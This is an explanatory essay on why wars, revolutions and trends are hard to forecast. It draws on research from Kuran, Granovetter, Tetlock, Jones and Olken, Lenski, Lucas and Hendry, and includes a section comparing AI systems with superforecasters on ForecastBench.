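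Under this argument, anyone who learns the secret can still forecast well. In February 2022, American officials with intelligence about Russia's plans warned publicly that Russia could invade Ukraine within days, and it did. Leaders may also be less rational than the model assumes. If they regularly overestimate their own armies, an observer who knows this has an advantage over them in forecasting.

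Fearon describes another cause of war that depends less on secrets. A country that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future power, but nothing obliges it to keep the promise, so a declining rival may attack while it still can. Outsiders can often see power shifting, so they may find such wars easier to anticipate. Gartzke thinks these wars are rare because both sides would expect them to be extremely destructive.

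### Why revolutions surprise the revolutionaries

In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's great upheaval. Weeks later, three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would stay in power.

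In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) collects these examples and explains them by preference falsification, his term for publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private one. People who hate a government may praise it while the opposition looks weak. Their neighbours take the praise as evidence that the government is popular, and hide their own hatred too.

In Kuran's model, a person's private view x runs from 0, full agreement with the government, to 1, full agreement with the opposition. S is the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides with the opposition when

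F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the social rewards of supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. When S, the opposition's public support, rises a little, people who were nearly ready to switch sides do so. That raises S again and brings in people with milder grievances. A small incident can therefore start a collapse even if nobody's private opinion changes.

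After a revolution, once it is safe to complain, people voice grievances they had hidden for years, and historians can use these to explain why the revolution had to happen. People in Eastern Europe hid their dislike of communist rule so well before 1989 that they misled one another about the chances of an uprising.

Kuran chose only revolutions that nobody expected, so his examples cannot show how often revolutions are a surprise. The theory is also hard to test in advance because, according to it, the important opinions are hidden. Anonymous surveys might reveal some of them, but even an accurate survey might not be enough.

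### One person in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. The person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

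Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins. A survey of the two crowds would find average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51, but Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

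If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The same sensitivity appears with more realistic crowds. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25%, then under this formula about 4% of the crowd riots when the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, and practically everyone riots when it is 13.

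In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) adds slight randomness, so that people are more likely to join as the crowd approaches their threshold but sometimes join early or hold back. This removed most of the unpredictability. In one version, where people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, someone waiting for two rioters has a 45% chance at each step of joining when there is only one, so a single gap in the thresholds rarely stops the riot.

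The case of the single replaced person is therefore a poor guide to real crowds, whose members are unlikely to follow exact rules. But randomness can also start a riot in a crowd where nobody has a threshold of zero, and this becomes more likely as the crowd grows. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this effect may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. An observer might then be able to tell that a country was ready for an uprising but not when it would begin, since that would depend on when somebody happened to act first.

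### How well do forecasters do?

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports Tetlock's study of 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades, they estimated the probabilities of tens of thousands of outcomes, such as whether a government would fall. On average, they did little better than random guessing and had trouble beating base rates. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Forecasts were most accurate one year ahead and close to chance at three to five years.

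Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments with about 500 questions on world events, most of which would be settled within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They called the top 2% of volunteers "superforecasters", and most of them stayed well ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were 100 days ahead.

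These successes are compatible with Gartzke's argument, because forecasters can score well by quickly updating their probabilities as news arrives, even if they cannot tell months ahead which crisis will become a war.

### AI models on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates half of its questions, mostly about trends, from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, mostly about events, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

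AI systems caught up with superforecasters first on the data questions, in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for those questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That month, a Cassi AI system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considered the overall results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead. AI still progressed faster than expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert predicted 2030.

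The dispute is mostly about the market questions. Each one comes with the market's own price, which amounts to a probability estimate by other people. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, asks how much the forecasters added to it. The benchmark's scale runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
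|---|---|
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. A few of 527 entries will look good by luck, so Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and after that none did significantly better than the price. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, and Dominus argues that they deserve a separate test because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi AI because it ranked highest, so luck may still account for part of its score.

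The baseline models scored 51.5, which suggests that they had almost no information about these events beyond the market price. But they lack the search tools that other entries can use, so stronger systems might do much better without the price. The questions are also a mixed test of foresight, because about half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered those outcomes nearly certain.

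The comparison with people also has problems. The superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been resolved by August 2026, while some AI entries had answered more than 3,000 different ones. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports concerns that each adjustment adds uncertainty and that, with enough AI entries, one will win by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

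## Would different events have led to much the same outcomes?

Nobody can predict when a war or revolution will start, but this may not matter much if another event would have led to a similar result a few years later. Forecasters could then ignore the events and study the conditions behind them. Structural determinists hold that large-scale conditions, such as population growth and the way an economy works, determine the major outcomes regardless of particular events. Their opponents stress contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone differently.

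### A substitute for Napoleon

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's co-author, made the determinist case in a letter of January 1894. He argued that years of war had exhausted the French republic and made a military dictator necessary. It was pure chance that Napoleon, a Corsican, became that dictator, and without him somebody else would have filled the place. Engels's evidence was that such a man had always appeared when he was needed, as Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell had. This argument is nearly circular, because Engels could tell that a society needed a great man only if one had appeared. His list could not include a society that needed one and never got him.

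Leo Tolstoy went further in *War and Peace* (1869), where he called great men labels for events. He thought historians should add up the wills of countless ordinary people, as calculus adds up infinitely small quantities. Tolstoy wrote that Napoleon could have prevented the 1812 invasion of Russia by not ordering it, and that his sergeants could have prevented it too, if they had all refused to serve again. But Napoleon's refusal alone might have kept the army at home, while one sergeant's would have changed nothing. Mill had made a similar argument about Themistocles at Salamis.

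The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed a more testable version in 1991. He used population growth to explain why states as different as England, the Ottoman Empire and China broke down at around the same time in the seventeenth century, and why the following hundred years were calmer. In his account, when the population grew faster than the food supply, prices rose and wages bought less, governments ran short of money, and more members of the elite competed for limited positions. Turchin developed this into what he calls structural-demographic theory. He describes history as a mixture of order and chance, and thinks that chaos, not free will, prevents accurate forecasts of the distant future.

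### Cleopatra's nose and the tape of life

Blaise Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the whole face of the earth would have been different. The Irish historian J. B. Bury titled his 1916 essay on chance "Cleopatra's Nose". He defined chance as the collision of independent chains of causes. One chain led to Mark Antony's power in Rome and another to Cleopatra's looks, and neither explains why the two met. Bury later wrote of the collapse of Roman power that "no general causes can be assigned that made it inevitable". But he expected chance to matter less as societies became more democratic and gained more control over nature.

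The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about evolution in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life, and concluded, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two versions of this experiment, one starting from exactly the same conditions and the other starting after a small change. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew on much of the same evidence to argue the opposite. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he thought evolution repeats itself because the world has a limited number of niches and only so many ways to live in them.

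### A matter of degree

Both sides of this dispute can accept that events have causes. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), treats necessity and contingency as degrees of stability. An outcome is more contingent when it is more sensitive to small changes in what came before. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, while a ball balanced on a ridge may roll down either side after a slight breeze, though the same laws of motion govern both. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* cites her definition and examines whether all or most of the possible paths lead to where we ended up.

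In a simple model, each year multiplies a disturbance by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, only 11% of the disturbance remains after ten years. If it is 1.2, the disturbance is six times as large by then. Most historical outcomes probably fall between these two cases. In a lecture published in New Left Review, the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm took a middle position, arguing that the structure of a society limits what can happen, determines some of what will happen, and lets us judge the rest as more or less probable.

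The definition also shows what someone must prove to call an outcome contingent. In *Large predictions in history*, Little suggests that Napoleon's march on Moscow might have succeeded if the winter of 1812 had not been so cold. But the French engineer Charles Minard's chart of the campaign shows 422,000 men entering Russia in June and 100,000 reaching Moscow in September. Some of the rest were guarding the flanks, but hunger, disease, desertion and battle had destroyed much of the army before the cold came. In a milder winter, many more men might have survived, but the campaign might still have failed.

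### Leaders who died by chance

It is usually hard to tell whether a new leader changed a country's economy or a failing economy brought in a new leader. Deaths from heart attacks and plane crashes avoid this problem because their timing has little to do with economic growth. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) identifies 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compares average growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

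The variance of the change in growth was 31% higher after these deaths than at other times. If leaders made no difference, it would have been no higher. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would make a country 16% richer after a decade.

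They found the effect only in autocracies, and it was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth, as Engels and Bury would both have expected. In autocracies, the change in growth could be large. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

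The average change in growth after the 57 leaders' deaths was almost exactly zero, so a forecaster who knew that an autocrat was about to die could expect an unusual change in growth but could not predict whether growth would rise or fall. The result also does not show how much difference Machel himself made. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contribution of individual leaders and found that few had a statistically significant effect.

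Assassination attempts provide another test, because luck often decides whether the target dies. Idi Amin of Uganda survived an attack in 1976 when a grenade bounced off his chest. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker actually used a weapon, and 59 leaders died. Before the attacks, the countries whose leaders died were similar in politics, wars and wealth to those whose leaders survived, so later differences between them were probably due to whether the leader died.

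An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if the attacker killed the ruler than if the ruler survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but considerably smaller after twenty, which gives some support to Engels, who claimed only that a substitute would appear in the long run. Between 11 and 20 years after the attempt, though, changes of leader were still 21 points more likely to follow the country's rules if the ruler had been killed. Killing the leader of a democracy made no difference to its institutions.

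Whether the leader died also had no detectable effect on the start of new wars. Jones and Olken remark that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have begun even if the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914. They add that their data exclude him because he was the heir to the throne, not the ruler. The average effect could also be zero if some deaths started wars and others prevented them.

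### Twelve populations of bacteria

Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of it in 1988, the year before Gould's book came out. He founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations they store a sample, according to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. They can revive the stored bacteria and rerun evolution from that point.

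In these experiments, evolution looks more or less repeatable depending on what biologists measure. Blount and colleagues find that initially identical populations tend to stay similar in overall fitness, but differ more in other traits and still more in their genes. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* notes that fitness rises along a reproducible curve, while the exact mutations and their order are typically unpredictable. In much the same way, technology costs follow a smooth curve, although the inventions that produce it are hard to predict.

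Shortly before generation 31,500, some bacteria in one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate. The medium contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present. After about generation 33,000, that population grew severalfold. None of the other 11 had evolved this ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The ability might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Zachary Blount and his co-workers, who first reported their results in 2008, tested these explanations by restarting the population from samples of different ages. If the first explanation were right, the age of the sample should have made no difference.

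*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that the new ability did not appear in any of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or in any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples from the first 15,000 generations. It appeared significantly more often in cells descended from later samples, so at least one earlier mutation had raised the odds. The odds were still very low, so even a population with such a mutation needed luck to evolve the ability.

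The experiment shows that one lucky change can depend on another even in identical surroundings. It is a weaker guide to human affairs, because natural selection keeps pushing populations towards whatever works in their environment, and Blount and colleagues see no clear equivalent in human history. Competition between firms or armies may be a partial equivalent, since it tends to eliminate those that do badly.

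Similar outcomes also become less likely the more the starting points differ. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

### Eight versions of one hit parade

Researchers can also rerun a social process on a small scale. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads.

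Downloads by people who chose independently served as the measure of each song's quality. In the eight worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The song "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th out of 48 for quality, yet it came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only an even chance of finishing in the top five.

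In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among the independent listeners. When the researchers made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads, the concentration increased, and so did the differences between worlds. An observer could therefore have predicted big hits, and that stronger social influence would make them bigger, but not which songs they would be. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty.

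In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts made a much larger change by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. *Leading the Herd astray* reports that most songs' false popularity or unpopularity became real over time, but that the very best songs recovered in the long run. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the success of the best songs was less contingent than the success of the others.

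The experiments probably understate how much people influence one another outside the laboratory, because the visitors could not discuss the songs and no one advertised them. On the other hand, the downloads were free, and people may copy others less when a mistake is expensive.

### A forecast for 2020

In a short letter published in *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin forecast that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He pointed to stagnant American wages, rising inequality, a surplus of young people with advanced degrees and fast-growing public debt. He added that the United States had seen bursts of violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another could be due around 2020. He suggested that governments might still avert the trouble, for instance with more progressive taxes.

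He later set out the full model, which combines three sources of pressure:

political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite competition × state fiscal distress

The first grows when wages fall behind the rest of the economy and when more of the population is urban and in its twenties. The second grows when more people compete for each elite position. The third grows when public debt and distrust of the government increase. Because the formula multiplies them, a low value for any one keeps the product down.

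Turchin and Andrey Korotayev tested the forecast in 2020 using an international database of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply during the 2010s in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Their article appeared in August, too early for the data to include that summer's mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd or the attack on the US Capitol the following January.

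The forecast was right about the direction of change, and someone who had extended the relative calm of the 1990s and 2000s would have been wrong. But the test was easy to pass. The letter included no probability or definition of how much instability would count as a success. If the theory implied a 90% chance of more unrest in the 2010s, and someone who rejected it would have said 50%, the success should multiply the odds in favour of the theory by only 1.8. Success in several countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because they shared a financial crisis and new ways of organising protests. The database also relies on newspaper reports, so some of the increase may reflect heavier coverage. Protests also became more common in many other parts of the world, which suggests causes beyond the wages and debts of the countries in the forecast.

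The 50-year cycle is the weakest part. Three bursts of violence are too few to establish a cycle, and there was no burst around 1820, when one would have been due. Turchin himself described the first quarter of the nineteenth century as peaceful in his 2012 study of American political violence.

Many historians doubt the approach. Robert Darnton wrote in a 1999 column that most of them had abandoned the belief in general laws, and *Nature* quoted him in a 2012 article on Turchin's work. Goldstone was more sympathetic, but cautioned that such methods were useful only for broad trends. Turchin's forecast was about a broad trend and did not include a pandemic or a killing in Minneapolis. If his theory is right, other triggers would have set off comparable unrest. The test did not examine that claim, because it relied on counts of actual unrest, and no one can count the unrest that would have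 happened without those triggers.

### The war of 1914

On the morning of 28 June 1914, a plotter's bomb bounced off Franz Ferdinand's car in Sarajevo and exploded behind it. Later that day, his driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to another plotter, Gavrilo Princip, who shot Franz Ferdinand. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that without the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the First World War might not have happened. In his view, the killing gave Austria-Hungary an excuse to attack Serbia, removed the most influential opponent of war in Vienna, and changed the minds of leaders there and in Berlin. He also thinks the danger would soon have passed. By about 1917, Russia's rearmament and new railways would have made Germany's plan for a quick victory over France unworkable, so German generals would have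 had less reason to risk a war. Another political scientist, William Thompson, replied that Europe's rivalries had made it ripe for war and that, as with streetcars, another trigger would come along if one was missed.

They disagree largely about how the risk would have changed after 1914. If a general war had a 5% chance of breaking out each year, and the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of war within 20 years would have been 64%. If the annual risk had dropped to 1% after three years, as Lebow's argument suggests it might have, the chance would have been 28%. Nobody can estimate these risks with any confidence from a single history. Europe had come through crises in 1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912 without a general war, but even if each had carried a 20% risk, there would have been a 41% chance of getting through all four.

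Both sides can be right about 1914, since a general war in the early twentieth century may have been likely while its date, sides and consequences remained open. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary when the war began, but it stayed neutral and then joined their enemies in 1915. The British cabinet was divided over whether to fight until Germany threatened Belgium. If the war had begun in 1917, Russia might have been better armed, and it is hard to say whether the Tsar would have fallen or Lenin would have come to power.

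### When a detail becomes a condition

Such details can matter to long-range forecasters because their effects can last. A revolution or a new border can change the conditions people live under for generations, and structural forecasts start from those conditions.

In August 1945, as Soviet troops entered Korea from the north, two American colonels had about half an hour to choose a line between the Soviet and American occupation zones. They picked the 38th parallel. By then the country would probably have been divided anyway, but their choice of line helped determine which government millions of people would live under. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person is now more than 20 times as high in the South as in the North.

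Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows how chance events can lead to a lasting outcome. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In every run the share of red balls settles towards a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Before the first draw, the best forecast of the final share is 50%, with a typical error of 29 percentage points. If the share is 50% after ten draws, the typical error is 14 points, and if it is 50% after a thousand draws, the typical error is 1.6 points.

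Someone who starts forecasting late in a run can therefore do very well, but only because earlier draws have already decided most of the result. Similarly, a forecaster in 1975 could have extended separate economic trends for North and South Korea, but in 1940 nobody had reason to expect that Korea would be divided.

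## When does a past trend stop being a safe guide?

A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and forecasters often don't know what those conditions are. Karl Popper argued this in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he contrasted trends with scientific laws, which hold at all times and places. One of his examples, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is a law that a certain kind of thread breaks under any weight of more than one pound. Someone who didn't know this law, but had hung a slightly heavier weight on the thread every day for months, would know only the trend. They would expect the thread to hold the next day's weight too, even on the day before the weight passed one pound.

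Popper accepted that trends exist, but thought that Mill and Marx had treated them as if they did not depend on conditions. For example, Marx expected a society's stock of factories and machines to keep growing. Popper replied that this would hardly continue if the population were falling fast. He advised anyone who relies on a trend to keep trying to imagine what would make it disappear.

Population forecasts based on trends have often been accurate, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* goes too far when it concludes from this distinction that no prediction can be based on a trend. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, also follows Popper but allows such forecasts if conditions are assumed to stay the same. He warns that this assumption becomes riskier over longer periods, because causes the forecaster left out have more time to take effect. The baby boom, for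 instance, reversed a decline in birth rates that had lasted for decades.

### When people adjust to a policy

A regularity that depends on people's expectations can break down because a government relies on it. In the 1960s many economists thought governments could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* why the policy might fail.

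In his model, producers see the price of what they sell before they know what has happened to prices in general. A baker who can charge more for bread, for example, can't tell whether people want more bread, which would make it worth baking more, or whether everything is becoming more expensive. Producers therefore respond to some extent, and the percentage by which total output exceeds its normal level is

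θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly producers respond when their own product becomes relatively more valuable, and θ (theta) is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output will be 1% above normal and firms will hire more workers. Over many years of unexpected rises and falls in inflation, an economist would find a dependable link between inflation and jobs. But if the government tried to use that link to raise employment by keeping inflation at 4%, people would come to expect 4%, and output and employment would return to normal while inflation stayed higher.

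The strength of the link can change too. If surprises in the general price level are typically as large as the price differences between markets, θ is 1/2. If a new policy makes those surprises three times as large, θ falls to 1/10, because most price rises are then just inflation.

Lucas concluded that a model could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. He was more hopeful about policies that follow a fixed rule the public understands, because economists might then be able to predict how people would respond.

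The historical evidence mostly supports Lucas, though it leaves open how quickly people adjust. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that the Phillips curve shifted substantially when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and again when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve for at least two years after the American central bank changed its policy in October 1979. Interest rates on loans of different lengths responded much more clearly. A forecaster who knew Lucas's argument could have expected the Phillips curve to shift eventually but could not have known when.

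The critique matters less for quantities that depend little on people's expectations. For example, a pension ministry that plans around a forecast of the number of 70-year-olds will not change that number much.

### Outliers and lasting shifts

In *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (2011), the econometrician David Hendry distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability. A quantity is intrinsically unpredictable if nothing known beforehand improves on its usual distribution, as with a fair die. Instance unpredictability comes from heavy tails. A forecaster may know how often extreme values occur but not when the next one will come or how large it will be. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution itself changes without warning, as in a structural break.

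Hendry considers shifts in a series' average level the most damaging to forecasts. Suppose a series has averaged 100, with a standard deviation of 5. A single outlier of 120 makes one forecast 20 too low. But if the average moves to 120, someone who keeps forecasting 100 will be about 20 too low every time.

Forecasters can protect themselves against a shift in the average by giving up some accuracy in quiet periods. If the values vary independently around their average, someone who always forecasts the latest value will typically miss by 7 instead of 5. After the shift, that person makes one large error and then misses by about 7 again, while someone still using the old average typically misses by 21. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs have the same protection because they start from the latest price, but they can still be badly wrong if the rate of decline changes.

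Explaining a break afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. Adding oil prices to a model of inflation may greatly improve its fit to past data, but Hendry points out that oil prices are at least as hard to forecast as changes in inflation. Even after a surprise, one or two new observations rarely show whether it was an outlier or the start of a lasting shift.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

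Some trends slow down because they approach a limit. Sales of a new product may double every year while few people own one, then level off when almost everyone does. A common model of this S-shaped growth is the logistic curve. For a series that starts at 1, doubles each year at first and has a ceiling of K, its value after t years is

K ÷ [1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)]

The table compares two such curves with exponential growth that never slows:

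| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, the three series are still within about 3% of one another, so measurement errors of 5% could easily hide the difference. Ten years later, the largest is 34 times the smallest.

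The slowdown also becomes visible late. The percentage by which the S-curve falls below the exponential is roughly the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. If the data are only accurate to within 10%, a forecaster can't expect to see the slowdown until the series has passed about 10% of its ceiling. In the last column, that happens around year 7, and the series reaches half its ceiling by year 10.

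Knowing what causes growth can help forecasters anticipate a slowdown that the past curve doesn't show. In 1970 the world's population was about 3.7 billion and growing by about 2% a year. At that rate it would have reached almost 11 billion by 2024, instead of 8.2 billion, but demographers had reasons to expect birth rates to fall. Wyman (2003) agrees with a critic that projecting population from the current growth rate alone can give absurd results, and notes that forecasters can assume a declining rate instead.

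### How often do technologies jump ahead?

Trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for past cases to help judge whether AI might progress abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 technology trends, though the project's main page gives the number as 38.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measures each jump by how many years early it came. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early.

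Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate and clearly departed from the trend. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a jump in any year, or about 2% over 20 years. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the data.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. One example is the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or conducts electricity without resistance. In 1987, a new ceramic material raised that record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but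 it suggests forecasters shouldn't assume the old rate will return after a jump.

The study's figures are rough. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so they treat the frequency as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Grace adds that much of the data is unreliable and that the method required many judgements. The rate also depends on the averaging method. Pooling the years from all the records gives only about 0.02% a year, because a few records include thousands of years with little data. Most of the jumps in the study came after 1800, so neither figure is a precise estimate of the risk today.

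A forecast also depends on which curve is used to extend the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship sizes. But the sizes of British warships also fitted a curve that rose ever more steeply and would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following it, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

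### The bomb, the cable and the missile

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. No one could have predicted it from the records of chemical explosives, because nuclear weapons used a different source of energy, which physicists had only recently learned to release. The jump was also specific to power per weight, and AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

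Before 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed that year, raised the speed of short messages to a level that the past trend would have reached 2,085 years later. The cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A working replacement came in 1866. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a cable and repeatedly raised money for them. Grace suggests that he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, in which case forecasting its date would have required predicting his persistence.

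The intercontinental ballistic missile was easier to foresee. In 1945 the fastest aircraft that could carry a military load across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 missile, first tested successfully in 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast to its target. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. A slower missile would fall into the sea, so the first to cross was bound to beat every aircraft by a wide margin.

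Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aircraft speeds. Grace argues that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic and estimated when rockets would reach the speed needed to cross. The jump would have seemed unpredictable to anyone who looked only at that record, because rockets did not appear in it until they were fast enough.

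### Why did memory chips become more expensive?

The price of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, fell from millions of dollars per gigabyte around 1980 to a few dollars in the early 2020s. Interruptions, including a sharp rise in 2017, did not change the long-term direction. Prices began to climb again in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. That implies an average price about 4.5 times as high, though part of the increase may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

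The main cause was demand from AI data centres. *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (TrendForce, 2026) estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending would grow 98% in 2026, and that memory would make up 47% of it. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that manufacturers moved production to server memory, which left less for phones and personal computers. By June the shortage had spread to almost every kind of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026).

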